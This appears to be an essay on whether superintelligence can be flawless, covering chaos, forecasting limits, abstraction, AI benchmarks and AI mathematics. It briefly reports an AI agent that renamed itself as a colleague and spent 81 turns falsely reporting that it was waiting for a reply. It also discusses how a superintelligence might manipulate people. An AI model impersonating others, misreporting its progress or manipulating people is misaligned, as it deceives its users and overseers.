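Even Laplace's intellect could not always be right if it had to announce its forecasts. A lamp could have a sensor that reads the forecast and makes the lamp do the opposite, staying off if the forecast is "on" and lighting up if it is "off". The intellect could privately know what the lamp would do, but any forecast the sensor read would be wrong. A weaker version of this happens when a warning of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads and the traffic jam never forms.

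### What better measurements buy

Exact data is the requirement that causes the most trouble in practice. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If an error doubles every *d* days, the forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ initial error) days.

Suppose errors double every two days. Instruments that are 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by about 20 days, because the smaller initial error takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to grow back to its old size. A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days, and a billionfold improvement adds about 60. Adding a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

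In principle, sufficiently precise measurements would let us predict an ordinary chaotic system as far ahead as we like. This may not be true of the atmosphere. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) gives an error-doubling time of about 5 days for large-scale weather, but only a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. Errors at small scales spread to larger ones. When forecasters remove the large-scale errors, the remaining small-scale errors grow much faster, so each further improvement in the data extends the forecast by less than the last.

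The result can be a fixed limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that removing the errors at the largest scale extends the forecast by five days, removing those at the next scale down adds two and a half, the next adds one and a quarter, and so on. However many scales forecasters measure, they will never gain more than ten days in total. In a 1969 abstract quoted in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that for some fluids the forecast fails within a time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Physicists call this the "real butterfly effect", to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

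Early estimates of the atmosphere's predictability limit include 7, 10 and about 14 days (*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, 2019). More recent simulations tend to give somewhat longer times. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that starting data ten times better than today's would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes by roughly five days, to about 15. If errors doubled every five days at all scales, the gain would be nearly 17 days.

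### A month of weather, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit is wrong, at least for large weather systems. They trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled in five days. Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI forecasting model trained on decades of past weather.

Researchers had GraphCast forecast the weather from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020. They compared each forecast with the recorded weather, worked out which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. Error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and every forecast improved. In a smaller set of 61 cases with longer forecasts, a standard measure of practical skill stayed above its usual threshold for 27.5 days.

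Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used knowledge of the outcome. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that suitable starting conditions exist, and say finding such conditions in real time is an open question. The grid is also too coarse to represent thunderstorms.

More seriously, the adjustments may not have brought the starting data closer to the truth. A chaotic model is sensitive to tiny changes in its input, so someone who already knows the outcome can use such changes to guide the model towards it. The adjustments might only have cancelled out GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted data to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, on the fourth day.

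Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens this doubt. Vonich and Hakim left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. So we can't tell from a better forecast whether the data or the model was at fault. They then accepted a change to the data only if it improved both models' forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64 percent to 10 percent, which suggests that the accepted changes were closer to real corrections.

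AI weather models also seem to leave out part of the physics. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) reports that they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures for forecasts a few days to two weeks ahead, and use far less computing power. But they do not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four recent models, although their errors did spread correctly to larger scales.

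A forecasting model can therefore be more accurate than every earlier method and still misrepresent how the atmosphere works. This also makes AI models unreliable for estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast. If the real atmosphere magnifies a tiny error within minutes and the model doesn't, an experiment using the model will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

### Forecasting human affairs

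Elections and wars are harder to study than the weather, because nobody has equations for them and the same situation doesn't recur thousands of times. The best evidence on how well people can predict them comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Sotala recounts Tetlock's two main findings, which seem to conflict.

Over about fifteen years, Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better at making long-term political forecasts than people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the experts weren't to blame, because the task was impossible. They suggested imagining that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

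Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project asked about events over shorter periods, such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. The best participants, called superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where always saying 50 percent scores 0.25, the superforecasters scored about 0.125 in the first year and the other participants about 0.185. In the second year the superforecasters' score fell to 0.035, though some of that fall might reflect easier questions. But the superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

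Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. One of their methods was to break a question into the things that would have to happen for the answer to be yes. If amateurs could beat analysts who had better information, the analysts were well short of the limit on what anyone could predict. Sotala concludes that limits to prediction are real but in practice do little to restrict what AI could achieve. This is convincing for questions a few months ahead. For the politics of the next century, a better predictor may gain little, since it would need to know about countless small events that haven't happened yet.

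Prediction also depends on feedback. Sotala lists professions in which experienced people perform well or badly. Weather forecasters do well because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right. Intelligence analysts do badly, since each case is different and they may never learn the answer. Faster thinking wouldn't supply the missing feedback, so a machine would have to learn from other subjects or make better use of the few cases there are.

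### Steering instead of forecasting

In an AI Impacts post on superintelligence and chaos, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson give two reasons why a machine might not be much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nothing can do it well. They think many forecasts about chaotic systems are that hard. They allow that a machine could still predict averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but the usual rainfall for the month is well known. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

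The human brain may be partly chaotic too. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though it isn't clear whether this affects the brain as a whole. If it does, some human behaviour may be impossible to predict, and a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period.

The AI Impacts post drew several objections when it appeared on the forum LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever happens. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the flippers can control it, rather than calculating its path for the next five minutes. Another commenter said that you would ask a trustworthy machine for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. For example, a city can build a flood barrier without knowing when the next flood will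 come.

Control requires much less foresight than a long forecast. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 41 percent in one day. A machine that could measure the system and correct it every day would never have to predict more than a day ahead. Another commenter went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push can have a large effect later. But the machine has to keep pushing, because the system soon drifts away from the plan if it loses contact. Other agents may also push back or deliberately act at random.

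Manipulation may not need precise forecasts either. A con artist doesn't have to predict a victim's exact thoughts, and one commenter observed that people of ordinary intelligence already manipulate others quite successfully.

These objections weaken the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence from being powerful. They don't resolve the problem with the strict definition, which is about prediction rather than control. For example, a machine might protect a city from every storm without being able to predict when the next one will come.

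### Which limits are certain

Genewein and colleagues use a single table to list the limits that would apply to any ASI, but these limits rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Limit | What it rests on | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem | Mathematical proof | No program can correctly answer every precise question |
| The speed of light | Well-tested physics | A machine can't use information that hasn't reached it |
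| Limits on the energy, speed and memory of computers | Well-tested physics | A machine of a given size can do only so much calculation |
| Imprecise measurements and missing information | Partly physics, partly the instruments available | Forecasts of chaotic systems eventually fail |
| Experiments that take time | Physics and the lack of precise enough simulations | Some answers have to wait for the world to produce them |
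| Limits on moving and shaping matter | Physics and engineering | Steering takes time, energy and materials |
| Problems that need too much computation | Largely unproved assumptions | Some answers may take too long to calculate |

The limits in the first row, including Gödel's theorem and the halting problem, will apply to any future machine. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent, computer-checkable set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But both results only rule out a method that works in every case, so a program can still correctly judge whether millions of particular programs will stop.

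The physical limits would change only if some very well-tested theories turned out to be wrong. Other parts of the table will change as technology does. For example, better satellites provide more data, and a better simulation can replace an experiment that used to take years.

Genewein and colleagues warn that none of these limits makes it easy to tell whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as "cure" ageing. Limits on computation often describe the worst case, while real problems may be much easier or may need only a good approximation.

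Some of the limits on computation are also guesses. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning "true" or "false" to *n* variables so that a list of conditions all hold, where each condition involves three variables. Some methods are faster than trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis is that the time needed by any method still grows exponentially with *n*. Many researchers have relied on this hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard.

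In October 2026 AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's refutation, which came with a proof that the program Lean had checked. Anthropic (2026) published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and one of its Claude models found the core algorithm without human help. Until then, one might reasonably have listed solving 3-SAT this fast among the things a superintelligence could never do. Less than exponential time can still be very slow, though, so the refutations don't make every such problem quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, then whenever a computer can check an answer efficiently, it could also find one efficiently.

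## Abstraction: what a flawless one would be

The strict definition requires flawless abstraction as well as flawless prediction. Mathematically, an abstraction is a map from every detailed state of something to one of a smaller number of coarser states. For example, a full description of a litre of air would give the position and velocity of each of its about 25 thousand billion billion molecules, but an engineer usually needs only the temperature, pressure and volume. A vast number of arrangements of the molecules share the same three values, and the map treats them all as one state.

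For an idealised gas, this coarse description answers some questions exactly. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of the gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Here *P* is pressure, *V* is volume, *n* is the amount of gas, *T* is temperature and *R* is a constant. Halving the volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure. But we can't work out from the three numbers where a particular molecule is, or which one will hit the wall next. More computing power wouldn't help, because the map has discarded that information.

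An abstraction merges different states into one coarse description, so nobody can tell from the description which of those states it was. An abstraction that preserved the answer to every question would have to merge nothing, and then it wouldn't be an abstraction. It can therefore be flawless only for a stated set of questions. The best abstraction for that set merges two states whenever every question has the same answer for both, and keeps all other states apart. Merging more states would make some answers wrong, and merging fewer would keep detail that the questions don't require.

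The colour count in the domino puzzle is flawless for a checkerboard with any two squares missing. If the missing squares have different colours, dominoes can cover the rest, and if the colours match, they can't. With four squares missing, equal colour counts no longer guarantee that dominoes can cover the rest. Removing both neighbours of a corner square, which share a colour, and two squares of the other colour elsewhere leaves the colours balanced, but no domino can cover the corner.

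### Summaries that lose nothing

Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" if it keeps all the information the data contain about some unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability *p*, and someone tosses it ten times and gets six heads. Every sequence with six heads has the same probability, *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴, so the order carries no information about *p* and the number of heads is sufficient. Recording only that number reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 possible counts.

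This assumes that each toss is independent. Someone who suspects that the coin tends to repeat its last result also needs to know the order of the tosses. Five heads followed by five tails would support that suspicion and strict alternation would count against it, even though both sequences have five heads.

A similar idea applies to decisions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. It can safely merge two states if each action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Suppose a robot is in a corridor of 1,001 squares with a charger in the middle, and it loses one point for every step until it gets there. If its actions are "towards" and "away" instead of "left" and "right", the robot needs to know only how far away the charger is, not which side it is on. That reduces 1,001 states to 501, and the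 best plan for the smaller version is also the best plan for the full corridor.

If someone then paints the floor on the left and penalises the robot for stepping in wet paint, the same abstraction becomes flawed. Two squares at the same distance from the charger now bring different rewards, so the robot has to distinguish between them.

Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a similar mirror-image case on a grid. He also studies coarser maps, which merge situations if each action has the same long-run value in both, even if the actions lead to different places. A taxi driver might find that turning left is equally good at two junctions, although the turns lead to different streets. Merging the junctions doesn't harm the driver's decisions, but the driver can no longer use the map to predict which street comes next. An abstraction can therefore be flawless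 for acting and poor for predicting, and the strict definition doesn't specify which it requires.

Majeed proves that agents with suitable abstractions can act optimally in a very wide range of environments, but finding those abstractions is a separate problem.

### Shorter or more accurate

In most real cases, dropping detail costs some accuracy. The information bottleneck, a method that the computer scientist Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, treats this as a trade-off. It measures both sides in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The best summary is the one that minimises

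(bits the summary keeps about the data) − *β* × (bits it gives about the question)

The number *β* sets how much accuracy is worth compared with brevity.

Suppose a town has four equally common kinds of evening sky, followed by rain the next day with a chance of 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent respectively. A forecaster could record which kind appeared each evening, merge the first two into "bad" (85 percent chance of rain) and the last two into "good" (15 percent), or record nothing.

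| Labels | Bits to record the sky | Bits about tomorrow's rain |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 2 | 0.405 |
| Two | 1 | 0.390 |
| One | 0 | 0 |

Going from four labels to two halves the record and loses less than 4 percent of the information about rain. Of the three options, recording nothing is best when *β* is below about 2.6, two labels are best between about 2.6 and 70, and four labels are best above that. The mathematics doesn't determine *β*, which depends on how much it matters to save memory and to be right about rain, so there is no single best summary of the sky even for this one question.

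With *β* fixed, a machine can easily find the best abstraction for the four skies, but with raw data about the world, it generally can't verify that it has found the best one. Genewein and colleagues point out that only a few strings of digits have a description shorter than themselves. The only way to find out how many useful approximate descriptions a particular string has, and how good they are, is to run every program up to the length of the string. Even that can fail because of the halting problem.

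### Abstractions that any mind might share

If the right abstraction always depends on someone's questions, a superintelligence with different questions might divide up the world in ways people can't follow. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the best case against this. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* states the hypothesis as two claims. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. Second, many different kinds of mind will learn to use approximately the same simple summaries, which are the concepts people typically use. On this view, the structure of the world makes certain questions matter to most observers, because most observers are far from most things.

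The forum post *Natural Latents* gives an example. Alice draws random purple and green lines on paper. She makes a copy, erases its purple lines and gives it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol, who knows this procedure, sees Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's. She can ignore the purple lines without making her prediction any worse. Someone who saw only Bob's picture and wanted to predict Alice's would also keep just the green lines, so both observers would arrive at the same summary from different pictures.

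In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about an environment but explain it with different hidden variables. They prove that, roughly, one agent's variable can always be translated into the other's terms if it accounts for everything that the parts of the environment have in common and an observer can recover it from the parts separately. The green lines meet both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no broader conditions would guarantee a translation.

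*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, reviews the research programme and formally proves several of its results. One is the "telephone theorem", named after the children's game of passing on a whispered message. In a long chain where each stage depends only on the one before, information about the start can be lost but never regained, so in the long run only the information that the stages pass on intact survives. In a sealed container of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble any record of where the molecules started, but the total energy stays the same. The review is critical of the programme's progress, methods and relevance to AI safety.

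A more basic objection is that "far away" depends on the observer. Temperature is a good summary for a person, but it would be little use to an observer the size of a molecule, for which the next collision would matter. Critics also argue that today's AI systems may have concepts similar to ours because most of them learned from text and photographs that people made, and so picked up human abstractions rather than finding them independently.

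Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only to agents that already make the same predictions. It therefore does not cover a superintelligence that predicts better than people, which might use distinctions that have no human equivalent. Some human concepts would probably survive anyway, as "temperature" survived the discovery of molecules. But the hypothesis claims only that capable minds share *approximately* the same abstractions, not that those abstractions are flawless.

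### Would a perfect predictor need abstractions?

One could argue that flawless abstraction and flawless prediction don't belong together in the strict definition. People use abstractions because they can't remember or calculate everything. Laplace's imaginary intellect, which tracks every particle, would have no use for temperature. By this argument, a perfect predictor would need no abstractions, and skill at abstraction would only compensate for limited memory and calculation.

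This is partly right. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Abstraction & Idealization* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the limits of human thought influence which simplifications scientists choose. She rejects the assumption that a mathematical model must be closer to some deeper reality because it is simple. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that a brain processes far more information than its owner can speak or write, so people have to compress what they know into a few words and rely on the listener to fill in the rest.

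That bottleneck is less severe for machines. Genewein and colleagues note that large human organisations need layers of managers partly because people communicate slowly. Each layer passes a summary to the one above. An AI chief executive could, more or less literally, talk to every employee. Such an organisation would need fewer summaries, and the ones it used might not suit a human reader.

But the argument fails for any machine that could exist. A machine inside the world has less memory than the world has states, so it must leave things out. LeCun (2026) uses cosmology as an example. Nobody can simulate the whole universe from the known equations, because the calculation is too big. But researchers could simulate a small cube in detail, train a neural network to predict what happens in it without the full calculation, and then use the network at a much larger scale. A superintelligence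 would face the same problem, even with more computing power.

Limited data is another reason to abstract. A machine with unlimited memory could record every falling apple it had seen, but it would still have to work out what those cases had in common before it could predict the next one. Yuan and Chua similarly argue that an agent should reduce its experience to a stable set of reusable concepts, because otherwise it would only memorise particular sequences of events.

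Even a perfect predictor, such as Laplace's intellect, would need abstractions to answer questions in human terms. If someone asked whether there would be a recession next year, the intellect could calculate the future position of every particle, but it would then have to decide which arrangements of particles count as a recession.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Games are a practical way to test whether a machine can form abstractions for itself. Yuan and Chua describe a player who has no manual and learns that water is deadly on one level. If water is harmless on the next level, the player should revise the rule instead of continuing to avoid water.

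ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games of this kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game works and plan how to win. People can solve every game. Before the launch, about 500 members of the public tried the games, and ARC Prize recorded the median number of actions taken on each level by those who finished it.

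Astra played in two main set-ups. In the standard one, which treats every company's models alike, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 percent. The other set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and Astra scored 99.9 percent. In that second set-up, at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

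Astra played the same games in both set-ups, so an inability to discover the rules can't explain the gap. More likely, its notes left out things it needed later, and it had to work them out again. Other figures fit this explanation. In the standard set-up, the score rose from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the second, it was above 96 percent at every setting, even with no extra reasoning. In the cases that both set-ups solved, the second also used 49 percent fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

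Notes are an abstraction of everything that has happened so far, so the standard set-up tests how well a model chooses what to keep as well as how well it learns a game. This makes 62.7 percent the more relevant score for the strict definition. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard set-up. However, the people who played the games kept their memories between moves, so the second set-up is the fairer comparison with humans in that respect.

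Astra's notes were often very compact. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, load and direction but leaves out the picture on the screen. In another setup, where Astra could write and run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, others for combat and moving guards, and one to check its predictions against what it observed.

Other models have caught up quickly. ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78 percent in July 2026. By November, the top scores included 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra's generation is at 99.95 percent on the same list, so these scores presumably come from the more generous set-up.

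A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would fall far short of flawless abstraction in general. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The designers have also divided each game world into colours, coordinates and turns, so the player has to find the rules but not choose the basic units.

### The abstraction barrier

Finding the basic units may be the harder task. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier" between AGI and superintelligence, an idea they credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models learn mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and cause. They may be able to recombine these concepts very well but not form new ones from raw data. If so, they would be superhuman only in speed and memory.

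Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

Genewein and colleagues are probably right about the model, but the example doesn't isolate the ability to form concepts. A person who had read only those books would not arrive at general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of experiments and better instruments, and the model in the example has neither. They partly acknowledge this by saying that a machine would have to test its new concepts against physical reality, which takes time however fast it thinks. They also suggest that AI could get past the barrier by learning through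 interaction with the world, or that large groups of AIs could reach superintelligence even if no single one could form new concepts.

Lerchner himself goes further in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), his paper on consciousness. Physical processes are continuous, while computers work with symbols, so somebody has to decide which physical states count as the same symbol. For example, chip designers treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Lerchner argues that only a being with experiences can make this kind of division, so computation depends on a conscious "mapmaker".

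Every symbol rests on some grouping of physical states, but the claim that only experience can produce the grouping is disputed. Eyes evolved to turn light into nerve signals without anyone planning the code. A neural network trained on raw sensor readings can also group them by whatever reduces its prediction errors. Lerchner could reply that people chose the sensors and defined the errors. That would show that the network's abstractions depend on human choices, but not that the network can only form abstractions people already have.

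A fairer experiment would give a machine the evidence Einstein had. Demis Hassabis has proposed training an AI only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) explains that Einstein could start from the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the behaviour of objects in free fall and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. The paper breaks this kind of reasoning into skills such as finding a regularity, stating it so that others can apply it, and using it to predict new cases. It tests models on invented worlds with different physics, where remembering a textbook helps less.

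Memory can easily pass for insight in tests based on real history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a fairly small open model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. One pair was Einstein's account of moving bodies and the older theory of an invisible "aether". The model was right 87 percent of the time when it could see the names and 48 percent when the researchers disguised them, where guessing would give 50 percent. But there were only five pairs, and the model got the Einstein pair right every time, even with the names disguised. Much stronger models exist now, so this is better evidence about how to design such tests than about a permanent limit on what models can do.

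Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, find that AI in physics has been moving away from theory. Human physicists went from predicting patterns to finding laws, such as Kepler's account of the planets' orbits, and then general principles, such as relativity. Early AI systems for discovery searched for explicit equations, while the recent successes are predictors such as GraphCast, which can be very accurate but offer no clear theory. In the researchers' view, AI still lacks the ability to ask the right questions and invent principles to guide a new theory. If they are right, AI may get better at prediction without getting better at abstraction.

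### New ideas in AI mathematics

Mathematics provides striking recent evidence about whether AI can go beyond human concepts. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Physics World, OpenAI said the model had applied ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. The model used existing concepts where few people would have thought to use them, and the number theorist Arul Shankar said that such models can have "original ingenious ideas". Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

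The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, is a better test. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof, announced in October, needed none. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques contributed to the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This fits the description of a system that recombines human concepts, but it also means that recombination can achieve much more than experts thought. Nor does solving a problem without a new concept show that the system couldn't have found one.

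Some AI results may contain new ideas. An unreleased version of Claude made progress on the distribution of the primes before AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American at the time that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". But a new idea for a proof is a smaller advance than a new concept like calculus, which changed the questions people could ask.

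The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, produced with Claude in November, is much harder to judge. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof consists of millions of lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that an ordinary written version would fill about 60,000 pages. Lean has confirmed that the proof is correct. Alpöge did not release an explanation in ordinary language, and he suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary.

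De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, the Lean code isn't a proof. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, but the theorem is still true, and checking it didn't require anyone to understand it. The important question for the abstraction barrier is whether the code contains definitions that would make the subject simpler for someone who learned them. Nobody can rule that out until people, or other machines, have worked out which parts of the proof matter.

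## Whether superintelligence must be flawless

No machine can predict everything correctly, and an abstraction can be perfect only for a fixed set of questions. Someone could accept both points and still think that a machine has to be flawless to count as a superintelligence. There are four main arguments for this view.

### Mistakes that people can spot

The simplest argument has two premises and a conclusion:

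1. A superintelligence is beyond humans at every kind of mental work.
2. If people can spot a system's mistake, they have done better than the system at that piece of work.
3. So a superintelligence never makes a mistake that people can spot.

Even if both premises are true, they do not show that a superintelligence must be flawless. They rule out only the mistakes that people can find, so a chess engine that loses only to other engines would qualify. The argument supports efficiency relative to humans, which is a much lower standard than perfection.

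It is also doubtful that spotting a mistake means doing better, since a reader can find a spelling mistake in a novel she could never have written. One mistake also doesn't show who is better overall. Suppose a machine diagnoses 99 percent of patients correctly, a doctor diagnoses 90 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, a hospital that sided with the doctor whenever the two disagreed would fix 9 of the machine's 10 mistakes but make 99 new ones. The machine is clearly better at diagnosis, although the doctor is sometimes right when it is wrong.

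The "human obsolescence" test that Genewein and colleagues considered keeps the sensible part of this argument, because a system only has to do virtually as well alone as with human help. The doctor improves the machine's results only if she can tell when she is right to disagree with it. The word "virtually" also allows for an occasional mistake that somebody catches.

### Finding its own flaws

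Another argument starts from self-improvement. A superintelligence better than people at finding errors would have a reason to remove its own, because they interfere with its goals. Each correction would make it better at finding the rest, until none remained.

The last step doesn't follow, because a system can remove only the flaws it is able to notice, so it can keep improving forever and still have others. The cause of an error can also prevent the system from noticing it. For example, an accountant who believes a tax allowance is £10,000 when it is £8,000 will get the wrong total, and will get the same wrong total when she checks it.

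There is some evidence of this in AI. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to recover from mistakes, cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a 2025 comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly at first, then corrected 26.8 percent of its errors. The strongest model answered 94 percent correctly but corrected only 16.7 percent of its errors. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, the strongest model still ended with far fewer wrong answers, about 5 percent against 25 percent for GPT-3.5. One plausible explanation is that a better model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it does make are harder to find. GPT-3.5 is now very old and the exact rates mean little, but the same thing could happen to a system at any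 level of ability.

Sometimes a system has evidence of its error and ignores it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to read 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 percent of those cases, no agent acted on it. The paper also describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

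A superintelligence would presumably not do that. But it might choose to leave some flaws in place, because checking takes time and energy. Suppose one answer in a million contains an error that costs $100. Another round of checking can save at most a hundredth of a cent per answer on average, so if the check costs a cent per answer, a sensible machine won't do it. A machine that makes the best use of limited resources will therefore make mistakes it could have avoided with more effort.

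### Long chains of steps

Long tasks seem to require near-perfection. Suppose a task has *N* steps, a system gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of success is *p*ᴺ. A system that is 99.9 percent accurate on each step would complete a 1,000-step task only 37 percent of the time. A superintelligence would have to complete much longer projects, so its accuracy on each step would have to be close to perfect.

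*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes this happening to AI agents, which can be reliable on short tasks and fail almost every time on long ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) considers the same mathematics from the other direction. The longest task that a system can finish with probability *s* has

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p* steps.

If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, a system has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 percent, and 6,931 at 99.99 percent. An improvement that looks trivial on an ordinary test can therefore make tasks ten times longer possible.

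Even if the formula is accepted as it stands, it doesn't require perfection, because some error rate above zero is good enough for any finite task. Its assumptions are also unrealistic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* notes that language models do not have constant accuracy on long tasks and may correct their own mistakes. People also finish long projects by noticing errors and fixing them. For example, an architect who draws a wall in the wrong place can usually move it before construction begins.

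Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much recovery matters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error. A run that contains an error has a 5 percent chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If the system has a 25 percent chance per step of finding and repairing the error, about 60 percent survive, even though it makes errors at the same rate.

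*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a more extreme version using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The leading models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle with only five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

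Their system gave each move to a separate AI agent that saw only what it needed for that move. The system asked for the same move again and again until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. It also threw out responses with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, since a model that gets the format wrong may have got confused about the move as well. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes against a single wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

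1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, a lead of three votes gives about a 34 percent chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of four raises that to about 99 percent and takes only slightly more than four votes per move on average. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models.

The method works only if somebody divides the task into small steps in advance and, for each step, the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model is right only 40 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of four votes picks the right answer just 16 percent of the time, and more voting makes the result worse. The Towers of Hanoi also has a known solution that an ordinary program can carry out. Meyerson and colleagues point out that they were testing reliability over many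 steps, which is fair, but research projects rarely come already divided into a million small steps.

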